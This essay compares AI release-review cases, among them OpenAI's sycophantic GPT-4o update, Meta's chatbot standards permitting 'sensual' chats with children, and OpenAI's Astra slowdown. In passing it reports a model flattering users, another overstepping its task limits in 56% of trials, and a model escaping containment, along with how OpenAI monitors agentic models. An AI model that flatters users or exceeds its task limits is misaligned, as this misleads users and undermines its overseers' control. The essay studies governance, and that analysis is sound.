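OpenAI followed its process and still released a harmful update, so this is mainly a case of means-ends decoupling. The process had no test for sycophancy, although one was feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was researching sycophancy but had not yet made that work part of launch approval. Commercial incentives probably contributed too. By April, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and flattery can raise it.

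After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the approval process, planned opt-in trials before some launches, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates. These changes would make it harder for a product lead to dismiss a concern because no metric supports it. But OpenAI did not specify who makes the final decision, or how strongly testers must object to stop a launch.

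GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But in October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That target gives a team a reason to want another update like HH, the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025, though it does not show that anybody weakened a test.

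### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's reviewers approved the chatbot rules that caused a scandal in August 2025, when Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that an internal document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Global News also carried the article, under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards* ran to more than 200 pages and defined the behaviour that staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. It listed approvals from legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist. The standards allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent damaging stories about living people if they added a disclaimer.

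Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to release the new version. It later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

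The passages were probably deliberate rather than a drafting error. The standards permitted romantic talk with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had thought about where to draw the line and put it in the wrong place. If Meta's other policies did forbid all of this, the company had two contradictory rules, and the people training its chatbots were working from the more permissive one.

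Nobody outside Meta knows what the reviewers read or whether any of them objected. A careful reading of 200 pages would take ten hours at three minutes a page. If the chief ethicist read every line and agreed, the explanation would be poor judgement, but if the ethicist relied on specialists for the section on children, it would be a shortage of time or structural secrecy.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, may also have put pressure on staff. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites a Reuters report that he had told them to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs seemed "boring". Meta did not comment on his role, and no published evidence connects that instruction to the passages about children. When the US senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta calling the inclusion of those passages "inexplicable", he repeated an earlier plea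 to keep minors away from its chatbots, so the company had already heard at least the general concern.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outsiders, including law professors and policing specialists, who could advise the company but not block a product. Axon sometimes followed their advice. In 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon said it would not sell the feature for the time being.

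In 2022, Axon consulted its AI ethics board about a limited trial of a Taser-armed drone, which police would use only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. A majority of the board advised against even this limited trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls a responsible trial would need, and began work on a public report.

On 2 June, a few weeks after that vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never reviewed a plan for schools, which would also have required extensive camera surveillance. Its members said that before the announcement they had pleaded with the company to pull back.

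Within days, nine members resigned and Axon paused the project. Smith said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation, and called it unfortunate that some members had left before the company could address their technical questions. In a public statement, the nine said they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. The resignations came amid a wave of public criticism, so it is impossible to tell which led Axon to pause the project.

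Axon had no finished drone to test or release. It announced the wider use without running the limited trial, which would have been the first real test. This broke no binding rule, because Axon had never promised to obey the board. The company went ahead because its chief executive wanted to respond to a national tragedy at once, and the board had no authority over the decision.

Axon followed the advice on face recognition for longer, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of face recognition on its body cameras.

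The independence of Axon's board helped bring the dispute into the open. The public learned of it within days, while the truth about the Bing test took more than a year to emerge. The board's members had other careers and gave up little by resigning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, by contrast, he was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million in equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop such clauses.

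### What a veto would have changed

The five decisions have different causes, so no single reform would have prevented them all.

| Decision | What went wrong with the review | Likeliest explanation | Would a veto for the reviewers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in Bing | Microsoft did not follow the process | Unclear scope, or a team unwilling to wait | Only if somebody had told them about the test |
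| GPT-4o launch | The tests took place, but in a hurry | A launch date set by the people who wanted the launch | Yes, if it included the right to move the date |
| April 2025 update | OpenAI followed a process that lacked the right test | Means-ends decoupling, reinforced by usage targets | Probably, since the testers already had doubts |
| Meta's chatbot standards | The reviewers approved a harmful rule | Poor judgement, or approval without close reading | No |
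| Axon's drone | The company ignored advice it was free to ignore | No decision right | Yes, but an outside board would need a contract to enforce it |

None of the five cases clearly involves a company loosening a rule so that a planned release would pass, as the supplier did with its pass mark. The closest is the argument over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, which resembles the disputes over how to interpret published frameworks. The public records also don't prove ethics washing in any of the five. Axon followed its board's advice for years on a feature it could have sold, and OpenAI's preparedness team spent heavily on tests whose absence nobody outside the company would have noticed.

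In the Bing case, a technical control that kept an unapproved model away from users would have been more useful than giving the board more authority. At Meta, the reviewers needed somebody to question their judgement, perhaps child protection specialists from outside the company.

### Why these cases say little about frequency

The public learns of these decisions when something goes wrong or somebody is angry enough to talk. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often companies bypass or overrule their reviewers, and they exaggerate how often doing so leads to harm. Suppose companies skip review for 100 launches and ten turn out badly. If five of those ten become public, but only two of the 90 that went well do, outsiders will know of seven cases, five of them harmful. Skipping review will seem to end badly about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

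Even with the true figure, no one could judge how useful the reviews were without knowing how often reviewed launches also turn out badly, as the April 2025 update did.

The selection of companies is also uneven, with OpenAI involved in three of the five decisions. This may reflect its conduct, but its former employees have also been unusually willing to talk, and it has faced a bitter lawsuit and intense press attention. It published a frank account of the sycophantic update, whereas a company that quietly withdrew a similar update would not appear here. Judging safety by the number of known failures would therefore penalise companies for being open.

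Cases like these can disprove general claims. Meta's standards, for example, show that an ethicist's approval does not guarantee a sensible rule. But to estimate how often such failures occur, an investigator would have to sample releases at random from a company's records, including uneventful ones, and trace what the reviewers knew and did before each launch.

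## Cases in which a committee or a rule did change testing or release

The known cases of effective review are also a biased sample, because companies have more reason to publicise their restraint than their failures. Still, even a few well-documented cases would disprove the claim that committees and written rules never affect a release.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

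OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that, in response, the company would pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitor everything the model did as an agent, and test it with government agencies and safety organisations.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed wider measures. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and a security incident, disclosed in July, that did not involve Astra.

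The written rule probably explains most of the restrictions on Astra itself. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, long before it had such a model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI now monitors all its stronger models during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August it added a requirement for Astra alone, covering every use of the model with tools. The threshold explains this extra monitoring of one model more easily than the incident does, since the incident happened to the whole company.

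The two-week pause resulted more from the incident than from the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes it as a step the company took after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. The pause also covered more than Astra. The framework had left a gap in which OpenAI did not monitor some training runs that used tools. The company wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework and promised to revise it, so in this respect practice changed before the rule.

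It is harder to tell how much the framework contributed to the hold on the largest training run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the threshold was relevant, but OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its new safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August. If the incident hadn't happened, OpenAI might have restricted Astra and let its other training continue. OpenAI would surely still have repaired its security without the framework, but it might not have treated an inconclusive test result as a reason to act.

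None of OpenAI's three posts mentions its Safety Advisory Group, so the case is better evidence for a written threshold than for a committee.

OpenAI also made a pause the default when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. By contrast, the committee for the electricity supplier's chatbot had only a right to object, and could lose its chance by replying late. OpenAI's monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing it covers, or about $2 million for every $10 million spent on running the models.

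Release testing changed as well. OpenAI built a new test based on the incident to check whether a model would overstep the limits of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI then judged Astra safe enough to release, and released it in September.

*OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a criticism from John Strand, who owns a security company, that AI companies had warned others about safeguards more than a year earlier without adopting them themselves. The new controls were also insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after a further incident. The August measures did change practice, but OpenAI itself decided when they had done enough.

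### Safeguards for a threshold nobody had confirmed

Anthropic had applied a similar rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that it was far enough below a capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not settled the question for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter standard, ASL-3. The lower standard, ASL-2, protects a model's weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect them against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, and to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm.

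In the system card for the two models, Anthropic also describes its decision to release a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. The company, the competitors and the policy were the same for both models, but only one received the stricter safeguards. A wish for good publicity would not easily explain that difference.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had also begun putting the safeguards in place when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. This presumably made the rule much easier to follow when Opus 4 was ready, because a company that starts building safeguards only after a worrying test has to choose between a long delay and an exception to its rule.

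A rule's effect also depends on what it requires when test results are inconclusive. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. The company can release the model without safeguards if the policy requires them only when a test proves the danger, but it must add them or keep testing if the policy requires them until a test rules the danger out. The second kind of rule also removes a reason to rush testing, since an inconclusive result no longer helps the launch. OpenAI used this second standard when it acted on what it could not rule out about Astra.

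Under such a rule, the company still decides how far below a threshold is far enough. The rule was also voluntary, as the critical post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out on the day of the launch, and Anthropic has since loosened other parts of the policy, including its promise to pause.

### A delay that no rule clearly required

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it then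 had. The extra time was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

No incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, and the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

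The delay fits Amodei's argument two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. But the same leadership set the higher standard and decided that the company did not meet it. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published threshold, whereas they could have predicted restrictions on a model with Astra's test results. The delay is therefore good evidence that executives can choose restraint, but much weaker evidence that a governance policy can require it.

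It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modeled how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. It found a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

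Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, because it would recur with every such model. Lifland's group estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a 37-day delay for superintelligence, a later milestone.

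The pretraining delay hardly slows AI progress, given the estimate of two to three days, but one of Anthropic's main reasons for it was better security. If the new protections are ready in January, thieves will have had no chance to steal the model from a less secure system. If training starts without them, the delay will have achieved little of its purpose.

The restraint may even have benefited Anthropic financially. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, but the rise gives little sign that investors expected the restraint to cost the company much. It also counts slightly against the prediction that investors would stop funding companies whose safety promises reduced their returns. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of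 its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement also came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The company's training schedule from before the decision would show whether this is true, but Anthropic has not published it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing.

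### A hospital switches off its sepsis alerts

In the clearest example of a committee stopping an AI system, the University of Michigan Hospital's committee for clinical AI took a sepsis model out of use. The model, from the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems, warned staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, covid-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients, which altered the usual connection between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began raising spurious alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the committee's decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. One of them chaired the committee, so this is an insider's account.

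The committee had the advantage that staff could see the false alarms themselves and the hospital could stop using the model without the vendor's permission. Switching it off also caused fairly little disruption because doctors and nurses were still looking after the same patients.

The model also missed patients with sepsis, a fault that was harder to notice. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the same hospital's records from 2018 and 2019 and found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all those admitted. Epic later overhauled the model. A committee that relies on complaints will tend to hear more about false alarms than missed patients, because a false alarm interrupts a nurse at once, while counting the missed patients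 took a study of tens of thousands of admissions.

### How these cases differ from the failures

The best-documented failures, such as OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o and Axon's announcement of a Taser drone, differ from these cases in only some ways.

| Question | Cases in which practice changed | Cases in which review failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the release? | Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic; the committee at the hospital | Executives at OpenAI and Axon, whose reviewers could only advise or object |
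| What triggered the review? | A danger that tests could not rule out (Astra, Opus 4); false alarms (hospital); the executives' own decision (Anthropic's delay) | A planned launch (GPT-4o, the April 2025 update); nothing, because nobody referred the test (Bing) |
| When did results arrive? | Before release (Astra, Opus 4); during use (hospital) | In a hurried week before a fixed launch date (GPT-4o); after users had seen the model (Bing) |
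| What resources did reviewers have? | Extra computing for monitoring (OpenAI); safeguards begun in advance (Opus 4) | One week (GPT-4o); no test for the fault that mattered (April 2025 update) |
| Who outside could check? | Agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI planned to involve; evaluators working inside Anthropic | Axon's outside board; otherwise mainly reporters and former staff |

Executives at the AI companies could stop the release in both groups of cases, so formal authority cannot explain why OpenAI held back Astra in 2026 but launched the flattering update in 2025. A better explanation is that OpenAI had a written threshold for Astra and had said in advance what reaching it would mean, while the only trigger for stopping the update was its testers' unease.

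Outside scrutiny also does not clearly distinguish the cases in which a committee or rule changed testing or release from those in which it did not. Axon had the most independent reviewers of any company in the table, but its chief executive ignored them.

There are only a few cases, and their circumstances differed in ways the table doesn't show. OpenAI slowed down just after an embarrassing incident, and Anthropic was under public pressure. The incident and the pressure could each explain some of the restraint that a well-written threshold seems to have produced.

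### What two design proposals would have fixed

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies audit their own algorithms in five stages before launch. Auditors first define the audit's scope, including what the system is for and whom it might harm. They then map the people involved, collect documents about the data and the model, test the system, and reflect on the results to decide which risks still need attention. Internal auditors can see designs and data that outsiders cannot, and they can act before anyone is hurt.

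The proposal is most useful where a company has the wrong test. Under it, auditors rank possible failures by likelihood and severity. Suppose the electricity supplier scores each from one to ten and multiplies the two scores. A wrong tariff might score eight for likelihood and two for severity, giving 16. A failure to hand over a customer who depends on medical equipment might score only two for likelihood but nine for severity, giving 18. The rarer failure would rank first, and somebody would have to design a test for it. A similar exercise at OpenAI could have put sycophancy on the list before April 2025, since the company already knew of the problem.

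An audit would have helped less with GPT-4o, whose testers already knew what to test but had too little time. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share interests with the organisation they audit, so a company needs a way to protect unwelcome findings.

Schuett and colleagues (2023) set out options for designing an ethics board rather than a single procedure. A company must decide on the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. Several rows of the table correspond to these choices. A binding contract might have restrained Axon, and a larger budget or more time would have helped the people testing GPT-4o.

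Even a board with excellent members and binding powers can miss a release that nobody sends to it, or receive the results only the day before launch. Its designers therefore have to decide what triggers a review and how long before launch the results must arrive. The Astra and Opus 4 decisions suggest that they should also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The supplier could combine the two proposals by having auditors start at the proposal stage, giving the committee a say over the pass mark, and delaying launch until the hand-over test has ruled out a serious problem.

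### When a veto makes reviewers lenient

Giving reviewers a veto could make them less willing to object. An adviser can raise a small doubt with little consequence, but a reviewer whose objection cancels a product will face pushback from everyone who worked on it. Holden Karnofsky made a similar complaint about Anthropic's old promise to pause.

The cost of the response affects the decision of even a reviewer who feels no such pressure. In the example with the $60 million fault, a $2 million test is worth running if its chance of catching the fault is above one in thirty. Suppose instead that the reviewer can only approve the product or cancel it, and that cancelling would lose $20 million. Cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of the fault is above one in three. A reviewer who thinks the chance is one in ten would order the test if allowed to, but would otherwise approve the product.

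Reviewers need some powers short of a veto, such as ordering another test, limiting the first release or requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, was able to release Opus 4 with extra protection instead of choosing between an ordinary launch and none. But a company may always choose the mildest response. If reviewers can order more tests but never refuse a release, they can do little to stop a product team that keeps failing the tests and wants to launch anyway.

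### Companies as their own witnesses

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the organisations that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which pauses to announce, how to explain them and which figures to give. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. This confirmation supports the company's account of its plans but does not establish which training runs stopped or for how long.

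A company's account is easier to check when it includes details. OpenAI gave the date it restarted its largest run, and its staff or a regulator with access to the records could contradict a false date. OpenAI also changed its explanation. In August it said the slowdown was a response to two developments, and in September it linked the two-week pause specifically to the incident. Readers who had only the August post could easily have given the framework too much credit.

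Lotz reports that Anthropic has gone further in one respect by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. They could see the original training schedule and find out whether the security work was finished before pretraining began. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators may publish unfavourable findings. Both companies continue to develop more capable models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August. Each will therefore soon have to decide again whether its safeguards are good enough.
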